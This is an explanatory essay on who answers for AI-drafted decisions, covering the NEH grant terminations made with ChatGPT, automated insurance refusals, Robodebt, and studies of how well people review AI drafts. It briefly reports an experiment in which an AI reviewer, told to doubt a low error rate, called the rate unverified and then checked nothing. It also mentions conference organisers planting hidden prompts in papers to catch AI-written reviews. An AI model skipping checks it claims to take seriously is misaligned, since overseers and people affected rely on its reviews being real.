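DOGE ended 1,057 of the grants because its lists marked them as related to DEI. At least 340 others lost their funding without that label. They dated from the Biden administration, and McDonald testified that the aim was to start with "a clean slate". Only about 40 grants from those years survived. A "no" from ChatGPT on whether a project related to DEI therefore gave it little protection. This supports the view that the organisation is the author, because DOGE's aims determined the outcome far more than the model's answers did.

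### Blaming ChatGPT

The government argued that if anyone had sorted the grants by viewpoint, it was ChatGPT. McMahon compared this to the excuse used by one of the comedian Flip Wilson's characters, that the devil made her do it. She wrote that ChatGPT was "the Government's chosen instrument". DOGE had selected the tool, written the prompt, set the test and adopted the answers. The government could not name a single grant that Fox had kept because he disagreed with ChatGPT's explanation. Fox also defended some of the answers under oath. For example, he agreed that a documentary about Jewish women forced into slave labour during the Holocaust counted as DEI because it concerned "marginalized female voices".

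McMahon held that the terminations violated the constitutional protection of free speech, discriminated on grounds such as race, religion and sex, and exceeded DOGE's legal powers. She declared them void and ordered the government to withdraw the letters, but did not order it to pay the grants immediately. None of these reasons depends on AI, and the grantees would very probably have won even if Fox had sorted the descriptions by hand. The ruling does not bind other courts because it is a trial judge's decision, and any appeal would go to the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for New York.

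The law firm Sidley's commentary on the case, *When “The Devil Made Me Do It” Is Not a Defense*, applies the same principle to companies that build language models into their work. A company that picks a tool for a task can hardly disown the result. But the grantees relied on constitutional limits that mostly bind governments, so someone harmed by a company's AI-drafted decision would need a different legal claim, such as breach of contract or violation of consumer law.

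The case also raises the question of which organisation is the author. The letters came in NEH's name, but DOGE made the decisions. McDonald testified that he "was the final decider". McMahon did not believe him, partly because he could not explain why some grants survived and others did not, and she called his name on the letters "a fig leaf". By contrast, the Fifth Circuit treated Judge Wingate's orders as his own throughout. Congress had given the power over grants to NEH's chair, so DOGE could not lawfully make the decisions even if it was their real author. On that point, McMahon's ruling is closer to the view that the designated official must decide personally. It supports the organisation view only on the narrower point that a body answers for the tools it uses.

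### How the prompts became evidence

At first the government gave the court 27 documents as the complete record of its decision. None of them showed how anyone had selected the grants, and none mentioned ChatGPT. In December 2025 McMahon ruled that the record was incomplete, because a court reviewing an agency's decision has to see the material that the decision-makers considered. She allowed the grantees to seek more through discovery, in which each side in a lawsuit can demand evidence from the other. The government then produced about 3,700 more documents.

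One of the spreadsheets contained Fox's prompt and ChatGPT's answers, so McMahon could compare the question, the description and the explanation for individual grants. Lawyers also questioned Fox, Cavanaugh and McDonald under oath. The American Historical Association's *Major Update in our NEH Lawsuit* describes how the association and the other plaintiffs used the records and testimony in their request for judgment in March 2026.

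This evidence probably changed the result on one claim. In 2025, before discovery, McMahon held that the grantees had not shown they were likely to prove that DOGE exceeded its powers. In 2026, they won on that point. The appeal judges in Chubut, by contrast, had no prompt to examine.

Sidley advises companies to assume from the start that an opponent in court may obtain their prompts and outputs. A cautious company might respond by keeping fewer of them, so holding organisations responsible depends partly on rules that require them to keep prompts and drafts.

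### The moral crumple zone

If the spreadsheets and emails had stayed hidden, McDonald would have looked like the man who cancelled the grants, because his name and email address were on the letters. He would have been what Elish calls a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash and protects the people inside. Elish argues that a person who absorbs the blame for an automated system likewise protects the system and the organisation behind it.

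One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve stuck open and let cooling water escape from the reactor. A light on the control panel showed only whether the valve had received the command to close, so the operators believed the valve had closed. They then cut back the emergency cooling, and part of the reactor core melted. A presidential commission found that the operators' actions had turned a minor fault into a serious accident, but it also criticised their training, their written procedures and the design of the control room, which gave them no control over what the panel showed.

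If one of the forty refusals the benefits official signs each day causes a scandal, the letter bears his name, not that of the person who set the quota. The agency can call the mistake human error, retrain or dismiss him, and keep using the same model with the same caseload.

Elish's idea does not excuse everyone who works with a machine. An official who has an hour for each file and the authority to change the result is at fault if he signs without reading. But if a careful person in the same job, with the same time and information, would have missed the error, most of the blame belongs with whoever designed the job.

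### Refusals at 1.2 seconds each

A dispute over the US health insurer Cigna involves a far more extreme caseload. In March 2023 ProPublica reported on Cigna's PxDx system, which compares the diagnosis on a claim with the test or treatment the patient received and flags mismatches. Cigna's doctors then signed the refusals in batches, and former employees told ProPublica that the doctors did so without opening the patients' files. ProPublica also obtained company documents indicating that the doctors refused more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. That comes to about 100 hours of work, compared with 5,000 hours if they had spent one minute on each claim.

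Cigna disputed the report, saying that PxDx was simple sorting software rather than AI and that the company applied it to routine, low-cost procedures after patients had received care.

Patients sued Cigna in California that July, alleging that it had refused claims without the individual review that state law and their insurance plans required. In March 2025 a federal judge dismissed some of their claims and let others go ahead. Judges assume the allegations are true when deciding whether a case may proceed, so this one made no finding about how long the doctors took or what they read. Journalists took the 1.2-second figure from company documents.

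If the allegations are right, Cigna is a better example of organisational authorship than the official with forty letters. He could at least read some of his files, whereas a Cigna doctor who opened every claim could not have come close to the alleged pace. The patients sued the company rather than its doctors. But each doctor held a medical licence and agreed to sign, so a reader may reasonably think they should bear some responsibility too.

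### Statutes that say whose decision it is

A legislature can settle authorship by declaring who the author is. In Australia, section 6A of the Social Security (Administration) Act 1999 lets the Secretary, the official who heads the responsible department, arrange for computer programs to make decisions under the Secretary's control. The law treats the program's decision as the Secretary's. Lawyers call this a deeming provision, because it makes something true for legal purposes whether or not it is true in fact. It avoids the difficulty in *Pintarich* because nobody needs to have reached a conclusion in their own mind. The UK's 1998 social security law differs slightly in requiring an officer to be responsible for operating the computer that decides.

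In practice, section 6A makes the department answerable for the decision under the Secretary's title, even though nobody expects the Secretary to have read the claimant's file. The claimant can challenge the decision as she would any other.

But a deeming provision does not make the decision correct. Under the Robodebt scheme, which began in 2015, the Australian government claimed back benefits after spreading people's yearly income evenly over 26 fortnights. Suppose someone earned A$26,000 in six months of work and then claimed benefits for the other six. Averaging produced an income of A$1,000 in every fortnight, including those without work, so the person appeared to owe money. In 2019 the government conceded in the Federal Court that it could not establish a debt by averaging alone. It eventually refunded or cancelled debts for more than 400,000 people.

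Section 6A was also written when government programs applied fixed rules. It covers a program only if the Secretary has arranged for its use and keeps control of it. If a caseworker pastes a file into a public chatbot on his own initiative, the chatbot is unlikely to meet these conditions. Even an approved language model might not meet them if its supplier can change it without the Secretary's agreement.

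### The problem of many hands

Critics of the organisation view fear that if the organisation is responsible, no individual will be. The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this "the problem of many hands" in 1980. So many officials contribute to a government's decisions that it is hard to say who is morally responsible for any one of them. Blaming the person at the top ignores how little that person may have known, and blaming everyone equally treats a junior clerk the same as a minister. Thompson preferred to judge each official by what he contributed and whether he acted in ignorance or under compulsion.

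The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied the problem to software in 1996. Many people write, test, buy and operate a program, and each can blame another. She also described a habit of using the computer as a scapegoat. The government's argument about ChatGPT, thirty years later, fits her description closely.

In the warehouse worker's case, the manager who bought the model assumed officials would check its drafts. The person who wrote the instructions assumed doctors always cite test results. Whoever set the quota had heard that the model was accurate, and the official who signed assumed the agency had tested it. Each of them had some excuse, but the agency still refused the worker's benefit for a bad reason.

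The NEH case gives the critics more support. The grantees sued Fox and Cavanaugh only in their official capacities, so the judgment is against their offices rather than them personally. McMahon criticised both men severely, but she awarded no damages, and neither has to pay anything under her order. When a court makes a public body pay, the money comes from taxpayers, so even a large award may not worry the people who wrote the prompt.

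Supporters of the organisation view reply that an organisation and its staff can both be responsible. A hospital is liable for a nurse's negligence, and the nurse can still lose her licence. In 2018 the British bank TSB moved its customers to a new computer system, which failed and locked many of them out of their accounts. Regulators fined the bank £48.65 million, and one regulator later fined the bank's former chief information officer £81,620 for not making sure that TSB had properly checked whether its main supplier was ready. After Robodebt, an inquiry found in 2024 that 12 current and former officials had breached the public service's code of conduct 97 times between them, although the government could no longer discipline those who had left.

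For AI-assisted work, Sidley recommends that companies name the people who write the prompts, those who check the output and those who remain responsible for the final decision. They should also decide what the final decision-maker has to know about how the AI produced its answers. Under such a rule, Fox would have had to tell McDonald about ChatGPT. That disclosure would not have saved the grants, because DOGE overruled McDonald anyway, but it would have made it much harder to present the list as the agency's own work.

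An organisation has to assign these duties before anything goes wrong. If it waits, it can choose whom to name, and will be tempted to choose someone junior. The duties also have to match people's powers. A caseworker can be responsible for reading a file, but only someone who can lower his quota of cases can be responsible for giving him enough time to read it.

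## The view that each judgment needs its own named owner

On a fourth view, responsibility should be divided by judgment, not by job as it is between the caseworker and his manager, because even a short refusal contains several judgments. In the warehouse worker's case, someone or something had to judge which of her papers mattered, whether the examiner was more convincing than her doctor, which rule on desk work applied, and whether to refuse her or order another examination. The letter carries one name for all of these judgments. If she asks why her doctor's twenty-minute limit on sitting did not count, the signer may be able to defend the outcome without knowing why the limit was discounted.

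Supporters of this view accept that a signer can take the blame for a letter and that an agency can pay for its mistakes, but they object that neither arrangement guarantees that anyone can explain a particular step. In Walton's hiring example, perhaps nobody at the firm could explain what the system counted as merit.

### Judgments that nobody owns

Ye (2026), in *When No One Owns the Judgment*, uses the term "unowned judgment" for the problem that arises when AI has shaped a claim, evaluation or decision and no person or institution is prepared to answer for it.

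Ye's main example is peer review. One reviewer reads the paper, forms her own criticisms and has a model tidy the wording. Another submits criticisms that a model produced and that he cannot evaluate. Both used AI, so a rule about AI use may treat them alike. The International Conference on Machine Learning had such a rule for some of its reviewers in 2026. Its organisers used hidden prompts to find apparent breaches and rejected hundreds of submissions as a result. Ye points out that detecting AI use does not show which parts of a review the reviewer delegated, or whether he could defend them. On Ye's account, a reviewer may use a model's criticism if he has assessed it independently, agrees with it and can defend it from his own understanding of the paper.

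Ye makes three proposals. First, people should describe what the AI did, since correcting grammar affects a decision much less than recommending its outcome. Second, institutions should set "judgment ownership checkpoints", points at which a named person must be able to explain a judgment, endorse it, respond to a challenge and take responsibility for correcting it. The checkpoints do not require a complete record of every prompt and revision. Third, institutions should let people disclose their use of AI without an automatic penalty, and provide a way to challenge and repair the work. Ye argues from peer review and journalism and offers no data, so how well the checkpoints work is unknown.

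### Tracing what the AI contributed

An organisation can place checkpoints sensibly only if it knows where the AI tends to make choices. *I Didn't Make the Micro Decisions* (Kim, Mindel and colleagues, 2026) presents CoTrace, a tool for finding those choices in the record of a conversation. CoTrace represents each goal as an outcome and a set of requirements, each small enough to check separately. In the paper's example, the outcome is a day's itinerary for Manhattan, and one requirement is a rest stop after lunch. In a benefit refusal, a requirement might be that the letter explain why the doctor's opinion carries less weight.

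A language model splits every message into actions, such as asking for something or adding a condition, and labels each action as shaping the goal, carrying it out or neither. It then scores how much each action influenced each requirement. Indirect influence counts too, as when an AI's draft gives the user an idea for a change. The contribution of a speaker p to a requirement r in a role ρ is

M(p, ρ, r) = Σ I(a → r)

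where I is the influence score and the sum covers every action a that the speaker performed in that role. When the team checked samples by hand, the labels were more than 90% accurate.

Kim and colleagues applied CoTrace to 638 real conversations with commercial chatbots about programming, data analysis, writing and planning. People did 75–89% of the goal shaping and models 11–26%, while models did nearly all of the execution. The models' share of goal shaping rose as the choices became more specific: they seldom set the overall aim, but they introduced 33% of the individual requirements in academic writing, 38% in planning and 47% in data analysis. If the same pattern holds in a benefits office, the model would choose many of the grounds for a refusal that the official decided on. The percentages may not carry over, since none of the conversations involved official decisions and some used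 models as old as GPT-4.

How the user gives instructions also matters. In a simulation where one model played the user and another the assistant, the assistant introduced 31% of the requirements under ordinary conditions and 70% when the simulated user gave only vague directions. The team tested two settings and found separate increases of 32 and 18 points, which are hard to reconcile with the 39-point increase, so the direction of the effect is more reliable than its size. An official who types "draft a refusal" will probably get a draft with more of the model's judgments in it than one who names the evidence that persuaded him.

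Assistants that had to send a message before each action introduced 43% of the requirements, compared with 24.5% for those that could act without comment. Kim and colleagues think having to announce a plan gave the assistants more chances to shape the goal. The method may explain part of the gap, because CoTrace works from the conversation and could miss a choice that a model makes without mentioning it. A drafting system that receives a file and returns a finished letter produces little conversation to analyse, so a low score would be poor evidence that the official made the choices.

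Ten people who had planned a trip with a model then looked at CoTrace's analysis of their own conversations. On a five-point scale, they lowered their rating of their own share of the execution by an average of 1.8 points. Nine said they had noticed something new, and one said, "I didn't necessarily make the micro decisions". Their average ratings for goal shaping barely changed, though they credited the model with slightly less of it than before. Individual ratings changed more, some up and some down, by an average of 1.0 point for their own part and 1.6 points for the model's. People had therefore misjudged the split in different ways, unless they were deferring to the scores on the screen, a possibility Kim and colleagues acknowledge.

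Two graduate students also used the tool to assess how other students had relied on a chatbot for an assignment. They saw much the same pattern of use, but one gave a student 0 and the other left the score at 100. A trace can therefore help an organisation find the judgments that need an owner, but people still have to agree on what the owner was supposed to do personally.

### Why journals refuse AI authors

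Scientific journals have already had to decide whether an AI system can take responsibility for a text. A few papers listed ChatGPT as an author soon after its release in late 2022, and leading journals quickly banned the practice. In January 2026, the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE) added a section on AI to its recommendations, which many medical journals follow. According to *ICMJE 2026 Revised Recommendations*, a summary by Enago, a company that sells editing services, AI tools cannot be authors because they cannot take responsibility for a work's accuracy, integrity or originality.

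If a reader finds an error in a table after publication, an author must investigate, explain it and correct or retract the paper. A model can generate a reply to the complaint, but it has no duty to get the reply right and no reputation to lose, so it cannot be an author even if it wrote most of the text. A person whose only contribution was to raise the money cannot be an author either.

The committee's long-standing criteria also come close to the named-owner view. Each author must be accountable for the work as a whole and should be able to identify which co-authors are responsible for which other parts. But the rule can only exclude those who can't answer for the work. It doesn't ensure that the listed authors can, and senior researchers have long put their names to papers they barely knew.

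### The benefit refusal with its owners named

Suppose the agency applies ownership checkpoints to the arrangement in which the official chooses the outcome and an AI worker writes the reasons. Before the letter goes out, the record might look like this:

| Judgment | What the AI worker did | Owner | What the owner must be able to explain |
|---|---|---|---|
| The examiner's report outweighs a doctor's letter that cites no test result | Followed a standing instruction | Head of medical policy | Why a test result should matter so much |
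| The scan, the letter and the report are the evidence that matters | Listed and summarised the file | Official | What he read himself, and why the rest is unimportant |
| The claimant can do desk work | Nothing | Official | Why he believes the examiner about sitting |
| The doctor's letter conflicts with the scan | Proposed the argument | Nobody yet | What in the scan contradicts the twenty-minute limit |
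| The agency should refuse now and not order another examination | Drafted the wording | Official | Why the evidence is already sufficient |

The gap in the fourth row is the most useful entry because the checkpoint stops the official from simply signing. He has to look at the scan, find a medical adviser who will own the argument, or delete the argument. If he deletes it and has no other answer to the doctor's letter, he may have to reconsider the refusal.

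The first row names someone the claimant has never dealt with. The official cannot change the standing instruction, so he is the wrong person to defend it. If the claimant shows on appeal that many back injuries cause pain without an abnormal test result, the head of medical policy has to correct the instruction and reopen the other cases it affected.

A list like this can include only the judgments that somebody noticed. If the examiner never asked how long the claimant could sit, the list would have no row for it. The agency could add a row for the strongest evidence against the outcome, so that the official would at least have to go back to the file and look for some. Somebody must also own the decision as a whole, because the judgments can each be defensible and still not fit together. The signer is the obvious person, so named owners would supplement the signature rather than replace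 it.

### When human and AI contributions cannot be separated

Critics can object that nobody can divide a decision between people and AI once each has adapted to the other. Mukherjee and Chang make the fullest version of this argument, about copyright, patents and liability for harm, in *Fluid Agency in AI Systems* (2026), which develops a paper they released in 2025. They describe modern AI systems as having "fluid agency", meaning that the systems act partly at random, respond to the history of the conversation, and adjust to a user's preferences. The user meanwhile picks up ideas and phrases from the system. After enough exchanges, an idea might be the system's imitation of the user or the user's reworking of an earlier suggestion. Mukherjee and Chang argue that even a perfect log could not establish where such an idea came from.

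This matters in copyright because US law protects only what a human created. One artist told the US Copyright Office that he had entered at least 624 prompts and revisions to make an image that won a prize at the Colorado State Fair. The Office refused to register the image because he would not disclaim the AI-generated material in it, which the Office found was more than trivial. US patent law poses a similar problem. An inventor must be a person who conceived the invention, but a drug researcher may have reached the crucial idea through months of exchanges with a model.

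But a claimant wants to know whether the reason for her refusal is good and who will correct it if it is bad. The official can examine the argument about the scan without knowing whether he or the AI first thought of it. Mukherjee and Chang count Australia's Robodebt scheme as a case of entangled contributions, because officials could not reconstruct how particular debts arose. Yet the fault was identifiable. The government had averaged people's incomes, which was wrong regardless of how much of each debt notice came from a person or a computer.

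Their own proposal also depends on someone being answerable. In copyright, they would presume that the person who directed the work is its author, if the applicant identifies that person, keeps records of the process and certifies that a human reviewed the final version. They would also put more liability for harm on the developers and organisations that control the risk. They name one person for a whole work because they think its parts cannot be traced to different sources. Ownership checkpoints require people to tell one judgment from another, such as the choice of rule from the choice of remedy, which is much easier than tracing where each idea came from.

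Part of the objection carries over to decisions. Suppose the official has worked with the same model for a year and has gradually come to give examiners as much weight as its drafts do. He can defend the refusal sincerely, but no one, including him, can tell whether he would have reached it alone. Cao (2026), in *What Makes Creation Human?*, argues that a person is the author of a creative work only if his own reasons shape it as it develops, and that the power to choose the final version is not enough. By that standard, an official who learns the reasons from a finished draft is not their author, however well he defends them afterwards. Ye's more lenient standard is enough for a claimant who wants an explanation and a correction, but a claimant with a legal right to the official's own judgment, as in *Morgan*, needs something closer to Cao's.

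In *Nobody Did This*, the proposal for the workshop that accepted Ye's paper, Imteyaz, Rifat and colleagues (2026) cite evidence that people often forget which material came from an AI, especially when they wrote some of it themselves. They also argue that a log of prompts and drafts cannot show whether someone could defend an idea under challenge. To demonstrate this, they plan to give groups a report, its drafts and a full log, and ask who had the central idea and who should answer if it is wrong. The organisers will write these materials themselves and already expect the log to provide no definitive answers, so the exercise can illustrate their argument but hardly test it. Still, forgetting and incomplete logs are good reasons to assign owners before a decision is issued rather than try to identify them after a complaint.

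### A form filled in by habit

A more practical objection is that officials will soon fill in the list without thinking. The table gives the benefits official three judgments, plus the argument about the scan if he adopts it. At twelve minutes a letter, he would then have three minutes for each of the four, including the time to read the file.

Hospitals have had mixed results with a similar device, the surgical safety checklist that a team goes through aloud before, during and after an operation. Haynes and colleagues reported in 2009 that deaths fell from 1.5% to 0.8% of patients when eight hospitals around the world introduced it. After Ontario encouraged its hospitals to adopt checklists, Urbach and colleagues (2014) found no significant change in deaths across 101 of them (0.71% before and 0.65% after), although the hospitals reported very high compliance. Some teams may have ticked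 the boxes without having the conversations. Ontario also began with a lower death rate, which left less room to improve, and the earlier study had no separate control group.

An agency can make empty compliance harder by limiting the checkpoints to judgments that could change the outcome. It can also have the official think through the case as the text is drafted. Yukita, Miller and Mackenzie (2025), in *Human-AI Writing as Distributed Cognition*, suggest that writing tools produce text in small pieces for the user to inspect, which would keep the user mentally engaged while delegating the writing. A benefits system could show the official the doctor's letter, ask how he would answer it, and only then draft that paragraph. Yukita and colleagues have not tested their designs.

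Spot checks would test ownership more directly. Each week, a supervisor could pick two of the official's letters at random and ask him, on the day he signed them and without the draft in front of him, to defend the judgments he owns. If he cannot defend one letter in five, eight letters checked over four weeks have about an 83% chance (1 − 0.8⁸) of including at least one he cannot defend. Managers who own standing instructions would have to answer the same questions. The agency must also accept an empty owner's box as a reason to delay a letter, because if it counts the delay against the official, he will learn to put his own name in the box.

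## Do reviewers catch the errors in AI drafts?

The person affected by an AI-drafted decision needs someone to catch the draft's mistakes before it goes out, regardless of who counts as the author. Whether reviewers catch them depends on how long they spend on the draft, what they check it against and how much they trust it.

### How much checking is worth the time

Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, treats checking as a search. An AI draft contains an error with probability q. If it does, a reviewer who checks it for V minutes finds the error with probability

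1 − e^(−V/κ)

where κ (the Greek letter kappa) is the average number of minutes it takes to find an error that is there. The formula comes from US Navy research on search in the 1940s. It describes someone who looks steadily without knowing where the error is, so that each minute brings the same chance of success as the one before. If κ is 5, three minutes find 45% of errors and ten minutes find 86%.

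Repairing an error takes R minutes, while an error that escapes costs c minutes of work later, for example on an appeal. Finding one therefore saves c − R minutes. The average total time per draft, counting checking, repairs and escaped errors, is

V + qR + q(c − R)e^(−V/κ)

At the start, checking saves about q(c − R)/κ minutes later for every minute spent. It pays only if this is more than one minute, so q must exceed κ/(c − R). As the reviewer goes on, fewer drafts still contain an undiscovered error, and each further minute saves less. The reviewer should stop when the share of such drafts has fallen to κ/(c − R), because from then on a minute of checking saves less than a minute later. Setting qe^(−V/κ) equal to κ/(c − R) gives the best checking time:

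V = κ ln(q(c − R)/κ)

Suppose that κ is 5 minutes, a repair takes 10 minutes, the loss from an escaped error is equivalent to 600 minutes (ten hours), and 10% of drafts contain an error. That error rate is far above the threshold of 5/590, or 0.85%, so checking is well worthwhile. The best checking time is 5 × ln 11.8, or about 12.3 minutes, after which 0.85% of drafts still go out with an error. If the office allows only three minutes, 5.5% of drafts go out with an error.

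| Reviewer | Minutes of checking | Drafts issued with an error | Average total minutes per draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does not check | 0 | 10% | 60.0 |
| Believes that 1% of drafts contain an error | 0.8 | 8.5% | 51.8 |
| Has three minutes | 3 | 5.5% | 36.4 |
| Checks for the best time | 12.3 | 0.85% | 18.3 |

The benefits official's twelve minutes a letter would look close to ideal if an error took five minutes to find. But he also has to read the file in that time, and an error in a 150-page file probably takes much longer to find. If κ is 30, he lets errors through in 6.7% of letters. Even with the best checking time, about 20 minutes, he would let them through in 5.1%.

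Under the formula, a sensible reviewer spends less time checking drafts from a more accurate AI system. If the supplier halves the error rate to 5%, the best checking time falls from 12.3 to 8.9 minutes, but 0.85% of drafts still go out with an error. The decisions become more accurate only when the system's error rate falls below 0.85%, at which point checking is no longer worth the time.

The calculation also assumes that the reviewer cares about all the consequences of an error, but most of them may fall on the claimant. If an error he misses takes up only an hour of his time, the threshold rises to 5/50, or 10%. At an error rate of 10%, he would save time by not checking.

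### Trusting the draft too much

A reviewer who believes that only 1% of drafts contain an error, when 10% do, will stop after about 50 seconds. This saves more than eleven minutes of checking per draft, but 8.5% of drafts go out with an error. Including the time lost to those errors, the office is 33.5 minutes per draft worse off than with the best checking time. A reviewer who trusts the drafts too little, and overestimates the error rate by the same factor of ten, wastes only about seven minutes per draft.

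These figures assume that each draft has at most one error that matters, that the reviewer decides in advance how long to check, that repairs introduce no new errors, and that the reviewer never raises a false alarm. The search formula also implies that anyone who looks long enough will find the error, which is doubtful if the reviewer lacks the medical or legal knowledge to recognise it. Lijo tried other search formulas and found that the exact results change, but too much trust in a draft still never makes reviewers check longer or let fewer errors through.

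*Counting the Bandages* is a preprint by Lijo, an independent researcher, and its only experiment used AI reviewers. Claude Sonnet 5.5 checked short briefs, each with nine figures from company accounts. Lijo planted one error in 30% of the briefs. The model could look up each figure, and he told it to count a lookup as three minutes and an escaped error as ten hours. When he told it the true error rate, no brief went out with a wrong figure. When he told it the rate was 3%, it looked up nothing in 29 of 40 reviews, and 22.5% of the briefs went out with a wrong figure. In another version, he warned it to treat the 3% rate as unverified. In 26 of those 40 reviews, it called the rate unverified and then checked nothing.

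The experiment supports the claim about over-trust but conflicts with another part of the theory. The formula implies that checking should increase gradually with the error rate, but in 96% of the reviews in one part of the experiment, reviewers checked either all nine figures or none.

Management consultants showed a similar pattern in an experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues, whose results Lijo reanalyses. The researchers had chosen a task that GPT-4 handled badly. Consultants without AI took about 38 minutes and were right 84.5% of the time. Those with GPT-4 took 31 minutes and were right 70.6% of the time, and those who also had an overview of how to prompt it took 26 minutes and were right 60% of the time. The consultants who used GPT-4 may have trusted it too much, or they may have seen little reason to check its answers because a mistake would harm no client. The data cannot distinguish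 between these explanations.

### Doctors who missed planted errors

Biro and colleagues (2025) ran the study closest to the situation of an official signing AI drafts. In *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care*, they gave 20 primary care physicians from 13 clinics in the Baltimore–Washington area 18 simulated patient messages, each with an AI-drafted reply. Four of the drafts contained errors, and the physicians could edit any draft before sending it.

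The PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, a summary for clinicians, reports that at least 13 of the 20 doctors missed each of the four errors in the AI drafts. On average, a doctor missed two-thirds of the errors, and only one corrected all four. Yet 90% of doctors agreed that the drafts were trustworthy, and 75% that they were safe to use.

According to a second summary, by the medical reference service epocrates, 13 to 15 doctors failed to deal with an error, and 35–45% of the faulty drafts went out unedited. If that range applies to each faulty draft, seven to nine doctors sent it untouched, and another four to eight changed something but left the error in. An edit therefore doesn't show that the doctor checked the draft against the patient's record.

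In Lijo's terms, a reviewer who catches a third of errors stops after about 40% of κ, the average time it takes to find one. If κ is five minutes, the reviewer stops after about two. The comparison is loose because some doctors may have read a draft slowly and still not known it was wrong.

The study is small and has no group of doctors who wrote their replies unaided, so it cannot show whether patients would have received fewer errors without AI. The doctors also knew that no real patient would read the replies. On the other hand, 22% of the drafts contained an error, and people tend to miss a larger share of errors when errors are rarer. In Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, people looking for tools in cluttered images missed 7% of them when half the images contained one, but 30% when one image in a hundred did. If checking drafts works the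 same way, a drafting system that makes fewer errors might make the remaining ones harder to catch.

Six emergency doctors in Seoul did much better on a single error. In *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* (Song, Park and colleagues, 2025), they wrote discharge notes for 50 test cases without AI and, after an hour's break, edited AI drafts for the same cases. One draft recorded a splint and a dressing that nobody had applied. Five of the doctors removed the false entry, and the least experienced left it in.

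One error is too few for a reliable catch rate, but the study's design may explain the difference. The Seoul doctors had recently worked through the same cases and written their own notes, so they could compare the draft with what they already knew. An official who first learns about a case from its draft has no such knowledge to check it against.

Song and colleagues also found that editing lowered the notes' ratings for completeness (from 4.34 to 4.23 out of 5) and correctness (from 4.45 to 4.38). The raters were three independent emergency doctors who did not know which notes had been edited. The edited notes were more concise, and the doctors who shortened them had apparently removed some useful content, though the differences in ratings are small.

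### Why few edits do not prove poor review

Clinics have far more data on edits than on errors caught, because software can count changed words. At the University of California, Davis, 31 doctors tried an AI scribe, which listens to a consultation and drafts the clinical note. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, Taylor, Jost and colleagues (2026) report the supplier's editing figures for 960 notes. The doctors changed a median of 9.0% of the words and left 14.9% of the notes unedited.

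The doctors could have read the drafts carefully and still produced these figures. They rated the quality of 356 drafts and found no problem in 68% of them, so a doctor who read each one carefully could have signed about two-thirds without an edit. Small edits can also be important. Correcting a drug dose in a 300-word note may change a single word, or 0.3% of the text, while a doctor who rewrites half the note in her own style may leave a wrong dose in place.

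Somebody also has to read the drafts because some contain dangerous errors. In 5.3% of them, the doctors' ratings recorded an error that could cause serious harm if left uncorrected, such as an instruction to take aspirin that was not part of the plan. Omissions were the most common problem, found in 18% of drafts. The true rates may be higher, since doctors could not report errors they overlooked. Taylor and colleagues did not match the ratings to the edits, so their figures can't show whether the doctors who made few changes had better drafts or checked them less carefully. The average share of words changed ranged from 1.9% to 69.3% between doctors, which draft quality alone does not easily explain.

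When clinicians edit, they mostly change facts. *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared drafts with final notes for 200 visits at the University of California, Irvine. Of 713 edited passages, 40.0% involved a test, procedure or order, 30.3% a symptom and 27.3% a medication. Only 7.2% involved language style. One clinician changed "one pump" of an epilepsy drug to 500 mg. Edits like this require someone to read the draft and know the patient. But Guo and colleagues selected only notes that a clinician had edited, and they did not count the errors left in the final notes.

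The most encouraging figure comes from dictation software. *For the record* (O'Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues, 2026), a review of 57 studies on AI in clinical record-keeping, cites research in which human review cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. A misheard word often makes a sentence look odd, so a reader can notice it without opening another document. Language models' errors are seldom so visible in the text. The review also warns that omissions may be especially hard to spot.

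### Review when output doubles

Even a reviewer who is good at finding errors will miss more of them as the number of drafts grows. By Lijo's figures, an official who spends twelve minutes on each of forty drafts a day misses about one error every three days. If the office doubles his load to eighty drafts and he spends six minutes on each, he misses more than two errors a day, over six times as many.

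Software companies have already been through such an increase. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a company whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 of doubling engineers' output with AI. Output meant pull requests, proposed changes to a program that a colleague normally reviews before they take effect. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The average active developer went from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026.

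The company's total volume grew even more, to 3.1 times its earlier level, because more developers were active. The number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times, so each had about twice as many pull requests to handle. Review changed in several ways:

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests that at least one person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a written comment from a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |
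| Pull requests that a person approved without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| Pull requests that an AI system reviewed | about 19% | about 84% |

The number of pull requests with a written comment from a person rose by about two-thirds, even though their share fell from 39% to 21%, because total volume grew to 3.1 times its old level. But the number that no person reviewed rose roughly ninefold. The median reviewer still wrote comments on about three pull requests a month but silently approved roughly twice as many as before. As with an unedited clinical note, a silent approval may follow a careful reading of sound code, but it seems less likely that silent approvals doubled because reviewers had twice as much time to read.

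Quality did not visibly suffer. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to open a bug fix in the two weeks after an AI-written pull request than to open a new feature. He and colleagues treat this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but they note that such measures miss many defects and code that will be hard to maintain. The company was also unusually well equipped for AI, with no limit on what developers could spend on the tools.

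The stable figures offer little reassurance for government offices. Software goes through automated tests, and customers complain when a faulty change breaks a product. If someone overlooks a doctor's letter when refusing a claim, the computer system keeps working, and the claimant may not know about the mistake.

He and colleagues advise companies to decide in advance which changes may go ahead without human review. Lijo gives a rule for this. If checking is no longer worthwhile once the error rate falls below 0.85%, an office would need to check 352 drafts of one type and find no errors to be 95% confident that the rate is that low. It would have to repeat the checks whenever it changed the model or the instructions. The rule also works only if the checkers find every error, which the doctors in Biro's study were far from doing.

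### AI systems as reviewers

The software company filled most of the gap with AI reviewers, which can read every draft without getting tired. Developers elsewhere have turned to them for the same reason. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), based on a survey and interviews, compared developers' use of AI for review with their difficulty in keeping up. The results did not support the idea that AI review removes the problem, but they are only correlations, and developers with the heaviest loads may be the first to try it.

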